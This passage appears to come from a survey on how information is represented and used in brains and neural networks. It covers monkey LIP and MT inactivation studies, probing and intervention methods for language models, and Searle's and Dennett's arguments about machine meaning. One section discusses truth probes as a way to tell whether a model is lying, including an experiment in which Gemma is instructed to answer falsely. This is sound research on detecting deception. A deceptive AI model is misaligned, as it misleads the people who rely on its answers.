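Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared the two areas in the same two monkeys. They first measured each cell's choice probability, which shows how closely its firing is related to the monkey's choice when the stimulus is identical. It is the probability that the cell fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the cell's preferred option than on a random trial where it chose the alternative. A value of 0.5 means that the firing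 predicts the choice no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing, and confirmed with electrodes that it had worked. To measure the effect, they fitted a curve to the monkeys' choices:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here P is the probability of choosing one of the targets, and x is the strength of motion towards it. The slope β measures sensitivity, or how strongly the choice depends on the motion. The midpoint α is the strength of motion at which the monkey is equally likely to choose either target, so it measures bias.

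| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys seemed able to do without LIP, even though its firing predicted their choices better than the other area's did. Silencing LIP didn't measurably change their bias either. But the drug had affected LIP. In a separate task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often.

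Katz and colleagues considered whether another part of the brain might have taken over from the silenced LIP. They saw no sign of recovery within or across sessions. In six more sessions they put both targets on the side that LIP served, so that the other hemisphere's LIP would be less able to help, and performance still didn't clearly change. They concluded that LIP's activity may reflect a decision that the brain makes elsewhere.

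The information that researchers find through correlations is sometimes a good guide to the information an animal uses. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, silenced small patches of the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, while monkeys were recognising objects. Silencing different patches caused different patterns of mistakes. How well the neurons in a patch distinguished the objects predicted which mistakes silencing that patch would cause.

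### The bias that wore off

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion about LIP in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They found that the cells that fire during the planning of eye movements were widely spread, so they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. They also tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trial to the last. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers genetically modified LIP cells so that another drug would inhibit them.

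In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, and between 80% and 100% of the time when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, and in most sessions it had nearly gone by about trial 500, though in one of the monkeys that judged dots, the evidence that it faded within a session was only borderline. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. The LIP cells stayed silent throughout, so they could not have caused the recovery.

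If a monkey performs normally with a brain area silenced, that doesn't show that it makes no use of the area when the area is working, because it may have switched to another source of information. Suppose a driver's fuel gauge breaks. She runs out of petrol once, then starts using the mileage counter to work out when to fill up. Someone who first checked on her a month later would find that she wasn't running out, and might wrongly conclude that she had never used the gauge.

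This doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Katz and colleagues' typical session lasted 409 trials, so a bias that took several hundred trials to fade should have produced some change within sessions, but they looked for one and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections left many relevant cells working, which would have weakened the initial effect and sped up recovery. They add that the earlier study's stimulus, with its conspicuous moving elements, may have given monkeys less reason to combine evidence over time. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither group tested them.

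The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias against one side, while the effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. They had silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, and the other LIP also represents the evidence for both targets, so a large loss of sensitivity would have been surprising. But damage to the parietal cortex can make an animal neglect one side of space, so the bias could reflect neglect of a target rather than a loss of information about the dots. At the end of the sessions, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, although their bias in the task had faded, so they had learned to compensate specifically in the task. The experiment shows that LIP normally influences these choices, but it is weaker evidence that LIP does so by carrying information about motion.

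A similar doubt applies to *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* (2025). It reports that rats with the corresponding region silenced detected fewer changes in a stimulus when they could choose when to respond. But they also made fewer false alarms, so they may simply have become less ready to respond.

### Signals in silent tissue

When muscimol stops the cells in an area from firing, other areas still send signals to it, and the electrodes that detect firing can still record local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations across the surrounding tissue. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, used these potentials to look for activity that goes with a decision but can't be helping to cause it. They mostly reanalysed earlier recordings from four monkeys. Two judged moving dots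 with MT silenced, and the other two judged shapes with V4, another visual area, silenced. Silencing made performance worse in both tasks.

The researchers calculated choice probabilities for fluctuations at different frequencies, comparing trials on which the monkeys did about equally well before and after the injection. For fast fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles per second), the average was 0.521 before the injection and 0.501, no better than chance, after it. For slower fluctuations (30 to 70 cycles per second), it was 0.526 before and 0.521 after. All these values are close to 0.5, but the difference between the two bands was consistent across the monkeys.

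The slower signal still correlated with the monkeys' choices when the local cells weren't firing, so it could not have influenced those choices through those cells. It may have come from areas that had already begun to decide, or from other sensory areas that were contributing to the decision. The faster signal disappeared, which Hou and colleagues take as evidence that it normally contributes to decisions. This inference is less certain because fast fluctuations closely follow local firing, so we would expect the signal to vanish with the firing whether or not the rest of the brain had been using it.

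The study also provides a neat counterexample to the decoder's dictum. A linear decoder could identify the stimulus from the fast fluctuations in V4 with 63% accuracy before the injection and 62% after it. An experimenter could therefore find the information in tissue whose cells had stopped passing it on. (In MT accuracy fell from 57% to 52%, a difference that was not statistically significant.)

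### What the methods can show about representation

Decoding can show that a recording contains information, and comparisons with behaviour can provide evidence that the brain uses it. Neither method can prove that it does, because a signal may correlate with a decision without helping to cause it.

Stimulation is more direct. If stimulating some cells makes a monkey behave as though more dots were moving left, the rest of the brain must be able to use that kind of activity. But it might not normally do so, because a current activates cells in combinations that may never occur naturally. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), a review of such experiments, explains that applying the current while the monkey looks at real dots should make the activity more natural. The MT experiments did this.

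Silencing an area can show that it normally contributes to a task, but silencing removes everything the area's cells do, not just one piece of information. A deficit may also be indirect, because switching off one area can disrupt others that depend on it. Because of these limits, the case for MT uses several methods with different weaknesses. Two findings are important here: monkeys with MT damage could still judge stripes, and stimulating MT biased monkeys' judgments in a particular direction.

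How much it matters that an experiment finds no deficit also depends on what kind of use representation requires. If a state must be making a difference now, it is doubtful that activity the brain can do without represents anything. If a state only needs to have the function of guiding behaviour, it can represent something even when another part of the brain would lead to the same choice. The driver's repaired gauge, for example, still represents how much petrol she has on days when she goes by the mileage counter.

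Even firm evidence that the brain uses some activity can leave open what that activity represents. LIP activity might represent which way the dots are moving or where the monkey is about to look. To separate two parts of the decision, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, had monkeys look at a blue target once they had decided, and only later at one of two red targets to report the direction. They recorded from 3,566 LIP cells in two monkeys. One decoder predicted when the first eye movement was about to happen, another predicted the eventual choice, and the two relied on largely different cells. The overlap was small, but about what would be expected if the two sets of cells were independent.

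According to So and colleagues, LIP represents decisions as plans for particular actions, with separate groups of cells for separate actions. If they are right, the cells that predict the choice are more likely to represent "look at the upper target" than "the dots are moving up". But in this task upward motion always called for a look at the upper target, so the recordings fit both interpretations. To distinguish them, the experimenters would need a task in which the same motion called for different eye movements on different trials.

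## How is use of information tested in an artificial neural network?

Neuroscientists who silence part of a monkey's brain stop many cells at once and can record from only a few of them. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can read every number inside it, change any one of them, and run the network again on the same input. The network learns nothing between runs, so it can't gradually compensate for damage as the monkeys did. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give this access to a network's internals as a reason to look for a language model's beliefs inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour.

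However, access to a network's internals isn't enough to understand them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that a language model learns its strategies in training rather than being programmed with them by engineers. They consist of billions of computations for every word, and the model's developers have to work out what those computations do.

### Activations and probes

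A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list, then does further calculations on that list. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations, and they change with every text. The model's weights determine how each layer's activations depend on those of the layer before, and they stay the same once training is over.

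A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. It does the same job as a neuroscientist's decoder, and researchers train and test it in the same way. For example, a researcher might train a probe to tell from the activations in a model's fifth layer whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The probe never sees the sentences, so if it does better than chance, the activations must carry information about the subject's number. As with a decoder, its success doesn't show whether the rest of the system uses that information.

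### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding proposes tests for three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations there, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, and they don't settle whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text.

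A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. The probe gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss, L, is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. No probe can have a lower average loss than the uncertainty that really remains once the activations are known. So for a property Z and activations h, the mutual information has a lower bound:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

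If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the subject's number. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a smaller loss. For the same reason, a probe may fail only because it was the wrong kind of probe.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher edits the activations to remove that information without changing what they indicate about other properties, then checks whether the output gets worse in the way she expected. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes these to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to 99% for "was"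 and 1% for "were", it still favors the singular verb, so the edit must have disturbed something else.

Harding illustrates the test for misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT incorrectly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher attributes the error to BERT's representing "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. They count as wrong because of how the downstream part of the network uses them.

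### Two units and one bit

Testing whether a unit carries information and testing whether the network uses it can give different results, even in a network with only two internal units. Suppose the network's input is a single bit, 0 or 1 equally often, which it copies to units A and B. Its task is to report the bit, and its output is connected to A but not to B. A probe on B predicts the input perfectly, so B carries a full bit of information about it, as much as A does. But holding B at 0 has no effect on the output. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, B's information is useful and in a usable format, but the network doesn't use it.

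Now connect B to the output too, so that the output comes on if either unit is on:

| Input | Normal output | B held at 0 | B held at 1 | A and B both held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | on | off |

Holding B at 0 still makes no difference, because A can turn the output on by itself. Holding A at 0 makes no difference either, because B can do the same. A researcher who tested the units one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither, although it needs at least one of them to output a 1. Harding acknowledges that back-up mechanisms like this can hide the effect of an edit.

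Holding B at 1 turns the output on when the input is 0, which would never happen in the first network. Writing a false value into a unit can therefore expose a connection that deleting its value would miss.

The table also shows that B makes a difference only when the input is 0, because the output then stays off only if both units are off. When the input is 1, A would turn the output on even if B were off. The network therefore uses B on only half of the occasions, if use means making a difference at the time. If use instead means having a function, the network may use B on all of them, provided that training kept the second connection because it helped, for instance by covering for occasional failures in A.

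### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Real networks have thousands of activations in each layer, and a powerful probe can extract almost anything from them. The activations usually preserve which word the network is processing, so a probe might learn from its own training that "dog" is a noun, even if the network had never classified the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to check whether a probe was memorising labels rather than reading information from a network. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word belonged to. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo couldn't contain the made-up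 labels, so a probe could only predict them by recognising words and memorising the label for each.

A linear probe, which works like a linear decoder, correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of its own, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more powerful one.

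Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points). The probe may have done better on the first layer only because individual words were easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that the control task doesn't much resemble a real linguistic task, because it gives a word like "love" the same label every time, even though "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of AI systems, presents them as the remedy for probes that are too powerful.

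*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches in internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trains probes to predict which patches will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the study shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

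A selective probe is better evidence that a network carries some information, but not that the network uses that information. A probe of unit B in the first two-unit network, for example, would pass any check of its quality.

### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deletion. They studied BERT, which learns by predicting missing words from their context. Their method has four steps:

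1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations.
2. Remove the directions in the activations on which the probe relies.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations.

Any large deletion could do damage, so they compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Three of the six properties they tested show how much the results varied:

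| | Part of speech (12 types) | Start of a phrase | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy | 92.3% | 85.1% | 76.0% |
| Directions removed | 264 | 36 | 738 |
| BERT's accuracy before | 94.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| After removing the property | 61.9% | 94.2% | 7.1% |
| After removing random directions | 89.7% | 93.8% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relies on part of speech when it predicts a word. It predicts words just as well without information about where phrases start, although a probe can easily find that information. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on the property.

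The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. BERT represents a word with 768 numbers, and removing 738 directions at random was almost as destructive as removing the chosen ones. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to BERT and retrained its output stage. Accuracy then rose above its original level for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that deletion must have removed other information too.

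The finding about phrases also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The input in these trials also included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

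### Editing a board

Rewriting a state is a more precise test than deleting it, as the example of the two-unit network suggested. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of the whole board.

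Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They never gave the model the rules or showed it a board, yet the move it ranked most likely to come next was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate rose only to 0.02% when they removed every game that began with one particular opening move from the training data, so the model can't simply have been repeating memorised games.

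They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. On the seventh of the model's eight layers, probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for similar probes on an untrained network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes two ways a probe could succeed without reading a board representation that the model uses. The probe might read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Or the model might track the board in one way while the probe relies on a different signal that the model doesn't use.

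Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the model continue and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. They did this for 1,000 positions that could occur in play and 1,000 that couldn't. Measured against the edited boards, the model's predictions without editing averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The results for the impossible positions are especially strong evidence, because the model can't have learned which moves went with those positions from any game.

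In Harding's terms, the edit made the model misrepresent the game so far, and its predictions then matched the false board. Robinson and colleagues tried something similar by activating place cells in mice, but with far less precise control over the brain.

One edit was often not enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, presumably because the record of the moves was still available. They therefore had to repeat the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards. Like the two-unit network, the model could compute the right answer in more than one way.

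*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model's record of the board is linear. Li and colleagues had concluded that it was not, because their linear probes for black and white had error rates above 20%. The model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Since the players take turns, the direction in the activations that goes with black discs on one move goes with white discs on the next, so a linear probe for "black" is not accurate across moves. Using the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", the researchers could edit this record with simple vector arithmetic.

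This discovery is evidence about the internal state's content as well as its use. On any single move, "mine" and "black" might apply to the same discs, but only "mine" matches the same direction in the model's activations throughout the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence from seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, that models learn the board.

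### From Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have reached by working out that Dallas is in Texas or just by associating Dallas with Austin.

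The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, components that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how these influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

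This is strong evidence that later stages of the model use those features to determine which state's capital to name. Damage alone might have caused a wrong answer, but it was very unlikely to produce the capital of California. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of the same research, describes another swap, in which the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym". When asked for the opposite of "small", the model then answered "little" instead of "large". But the researchers selected the prompts they analysed, so we can't tell from these results how often the model reasons in such steps.

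More recent work examines whether models plan ahead. A probe may be able to predict a later event in a story from a model's present activations, but the model could be using that information either to prepare for the event or merely to write the current sentence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests separately whether probes can predict future events and whether changing the activations changes which events the model later writes.

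### Signals of truth

If a language model has a state that distinguishes true statements from false ones, researchers might be able to tell what it believes, and whether it is lying. Several groups have trained probes to look for such a state. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that it would have to meet, each of them a matter of degree, before it made sense to call it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings are mostly right about statements that the model ought to know.
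- **Coherence:** the readings are consistent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true, and rephrasing a statement makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was right more than 80% of the time about common facts, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probe on other negated sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just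 as consistent across a set of statements as one that tracks truth. The direction for truth may also not be uniform. Marks and Tegmark found that it can differ even between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negative ones about cities.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses the number of a noun. If we change "people" from plural to singular inside a model, it should predict "is" instead of "are". But a belief has no single effect on behaviour, since a model needs accurate beliefs to deceive someone as much as to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at tasks that depend on a belief indirectly. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If we change its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was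 probably using that state as a belief.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe relies on the same features as the model. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly about a series of factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked these features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

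Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the truth probe and for influence on the model's answers changed 13% of those answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed for the overlapping features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The overlapping features were likely to have larger effects anyway, because the researchers had picked them partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful finding is that a truth probe can rely heavily on a feature that has very little effect on the model's answers.

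But it isn't clear that even the overlapping features represent truth. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". If the features meant "this statement is true", removing them should have made a model that was trying to lie say "True" more often, not less, because it would have taken more statements to be false. Gemma didn't lie consistently, and still answered correctly 40% of the time, but the result seems to fit "I'm about to answer 'True'" at least as well as "this statement is true". The umbrella test would help tell these apart, because none of its possible answers is "True" or "False".

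### The probe and the real reader

An edit can test whether a network uses some information only if it changes that information in the form the network reads. Researchers don't know that form, so they use probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network. A probe may miss information the network uses if it is too weak, or find information the network could never extract if it is too strong. Tiwari and colleagues' two rankings suggest that the mismatch between probe and network can be large even when the probe is accurate.

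Harding's solution is to consider every probe that could plausibly work as the network does. For example, we might accept only linear probes that are no larger than necessary. In practice, researchers would train several such probes and count a property as erased only if all of them predicted it with less certainty. Harding uses this standard to criticise amnesic probing, which deletes only what linear probes can find. A more powerful probe can still recover some of the property afterwards, and amnesic probing may also delete other properties that share the same directions.

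*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the part of the model that turns activations into words, rather than a trained probe, to calculate how to edit the activations. The edit therefore depends on a component the model itself uses to read them. The drawback is that an edit designed to change what the model writes is likely to do so, whether or not the activations represented the property in question.

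Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding recommends keeping edits small and checking many other properties, since probes take little compute to train. Sometimes two properties may be so closely linked that no edit can change one without changing the other. She thinks it may then be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

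### Unnatural states

The two-unit network also illustrates a problem with deletion. Holding B at 0 removes its information about the input, since a constant carries no information. But B is also normally 0 when the input is 0, so it still affects the output as if the input were 0. We might instead hold B at 0.5, which favors neither value. Harding's test requires something like this, because the intervention should make a probe's reading uncertain. But B is never 0.5 in normal operation, and the resulting output may depend on details of the wiring that have no effect when B is 0 or 1.

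An edit to a large network can produce activations unlike any that a real text would cause. Harding notes that this could cause strange behaviour and that the effects could grow with each layer. She suggests examining how an edit affects the next layer's predictions before looking at the final output. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and found that removing the overlapping features reduced the overall size of the activations by only 5.7% on average.

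Researchers can also copy in activations from a real text that differs only in the relevant property. The copied state is natural, at least on its own. But Harding points out that this assumes the network represented that text correctly, which may be part of what the researchers want to find out.

There are many ways to make a network worse, so a drop in accuracy may come from damage alone, as with the 738 directions that Elazar and colleagues removed. Damage is much less likely to make a model predict the legal moves for a board that could never occur. Even then, the edit shows only that later layers can respond to a state, not that they depend on it when nobody interferes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. If the direct route were enough by itself, the Texas features would be connected to the answer but make no difference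 to it, like unit B when the input is 1.

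## Do machines only borrow their meaning from designers and users?

The Othello model in the previous section keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict moves. Someone could accept this and still argue that the record is about a board only because people invented the game, generated the lists of moves and trained the network on them. The record's meaning would then be derived from people, like that of printed words, and the same might be true of every state of every machine.

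Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate this view with the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. Suppose someone puts an encyclopedia full of such sentences into a computer and turns its index into a program that answers typed questions. The program seems to be a tool, just as the book was, even if a naive user might think she was talking to someone who knew about Napoleon. It seems to be about Napoleon only because people made it for finding out about things like him.

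A chess computer is a harder case, because it has something like a goal and some of its internal states stand for positions on the board. One can still say that the meaning of these states is derived too, because engineers gave the computer its goal. Dennett and Haugeland say that this line of thought is persuasive but isn't really an argument. It leaves open what a machine would need to have meaning of its own.

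### The thirsty lawn

Searle distinguishes three ways of talking about meaning. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, a thesis on Searle's philosophy, gives his examples, all of which concern thirst:

- **Intrinsic meaning:** A woman who has drunk nothing all day says that she is thirsty. If this is true, she has a desire that is about water, whatever anyone else thinks.
- **Derived meaning:** A French sentence means "I am very thirsty". It really does mean this, but only because French speakers use it that way.
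- **As-if meaning:** A man says that his lawn is thirsty. This is a metaphor for how much water the lawn would absorb, and nothing in the lawn is about water.

Searle's "intrinsic" meaning is original because it does not come from another mind. He also thinks the brain's causal powers produce it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he regards it as biologically more basic than the meaning of language.

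People often describe machines as if they had minds. Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is an automatic door that "knows" when to open. He thinks such descriptions come naturally to us because our tools are extensions of our purposes. The door doesn't literally know anything, but its sensor's signal could still have derived meaning, because engineers put the sensor there to indicate that someone is coming.

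Searle argues that anyone who rejects the as-if category will have to attribute minds to everything, because everything follows the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule. Jafarov considers this unfair to Dennett, who also refuses to credit just anything with beliefs. Physics already explains why a lectern doesn't move, so we don't need to say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

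### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument about machines concerns a program by Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues. The program answered questions about simple stories by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives badly burned and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story didn't include this. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

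Searle asks us to imagine him doing the program's work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with further rules for choosing which symbols to pass back.
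4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he passes back answers.
5. With practice, he gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle would still not understand a word of the stories. A computer running the program does only what he does, so running the program wouldn't make it understand them either.

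The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the reasoning more formally. The target is "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. If this view is true, there is a program that would make anything running it understand Chinese. But Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese, so the view is false. Searle also concludes that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of its programmers and users.

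Searle regards brains as machines, and says that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would also have thoughts. He considers it an empirical question whether these powers require the brain's particular chemistry, like the question of whether photosynthesis requires chlorophyll.

### Who would understand the Chinese?

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for a hamburger referred to hamburgers.

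Some philosophers think there would then be two minds in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by David Cole, who supposes that the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be about Searle's height or breakfast. If running the program created someone who understood Chinese, that person wouldn't be Searle, so we can't rule out such a person by asking Searle what he understands.

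Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach could also be described as running a program. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the systems reply as proof that the room understands Chinese. But Searle also needs to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the fact that he doesn't understand it himself is not enough to show that.

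The robot reply is more relevant to representation. The idea is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that a program isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he passes on move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before.

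Fodor replied that a connection running through a little man in the robot's head might be the wrong kind, which wouldn't show that no connection would work. The frog in earlier sections suggests a further reply, since its tongue system uses signals about food without understanding them. If a state of the robot carries information about a wall and steers the robot's legs around it, it doesn't seem to matter whether the part that passes on the signal knows what a wall is. Searle's test is for understanding, and representation may require much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that his original argument doesn't directly support his later, broader conclusions about consciousness and intentionality.

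Other critics argue that a running computer is more than a set of formal rules. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that a recipe is only a string of symbols, and no string of symbols is enough to make something crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. Searle answers that a computer's other physical properties have nothing to do with its program, since a man turning valves in a network of water pipes could run the same program.

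Searle then has to explain which physical properties matter, and he says little beyond citing the causal powers of the brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing someone's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. She would presumably go on speaking as before, but on Searle's view she might at some point stop meaning anything by her words. It is hard to see which chip would make the difference, or why.

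### A coin checker in Panama

Dennett thinks that people don't have original meaning in Searle's sense either. His argument begins with a machine whose states, everyone agrees, have only derived meaning. An American drinks machine contains a device, which he calls a "two-bitser", for accepting quarters and rejecting everything else. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into an internal state, Q. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into Q, the device has made a mistake. But it responds in the same way to quarters and to such slugs, so it is a quarter detector rather than a "quarter or slug" detector only because that is what its makers and users want.

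Suppose someone installs the device in Panama. According to Dennett and Haugeland, standard vending machines can't distinguish American quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. The Panamanian owner wants the device to accept quarter-balboas. Going into Q is now correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and a mistake when it is an American quarter, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

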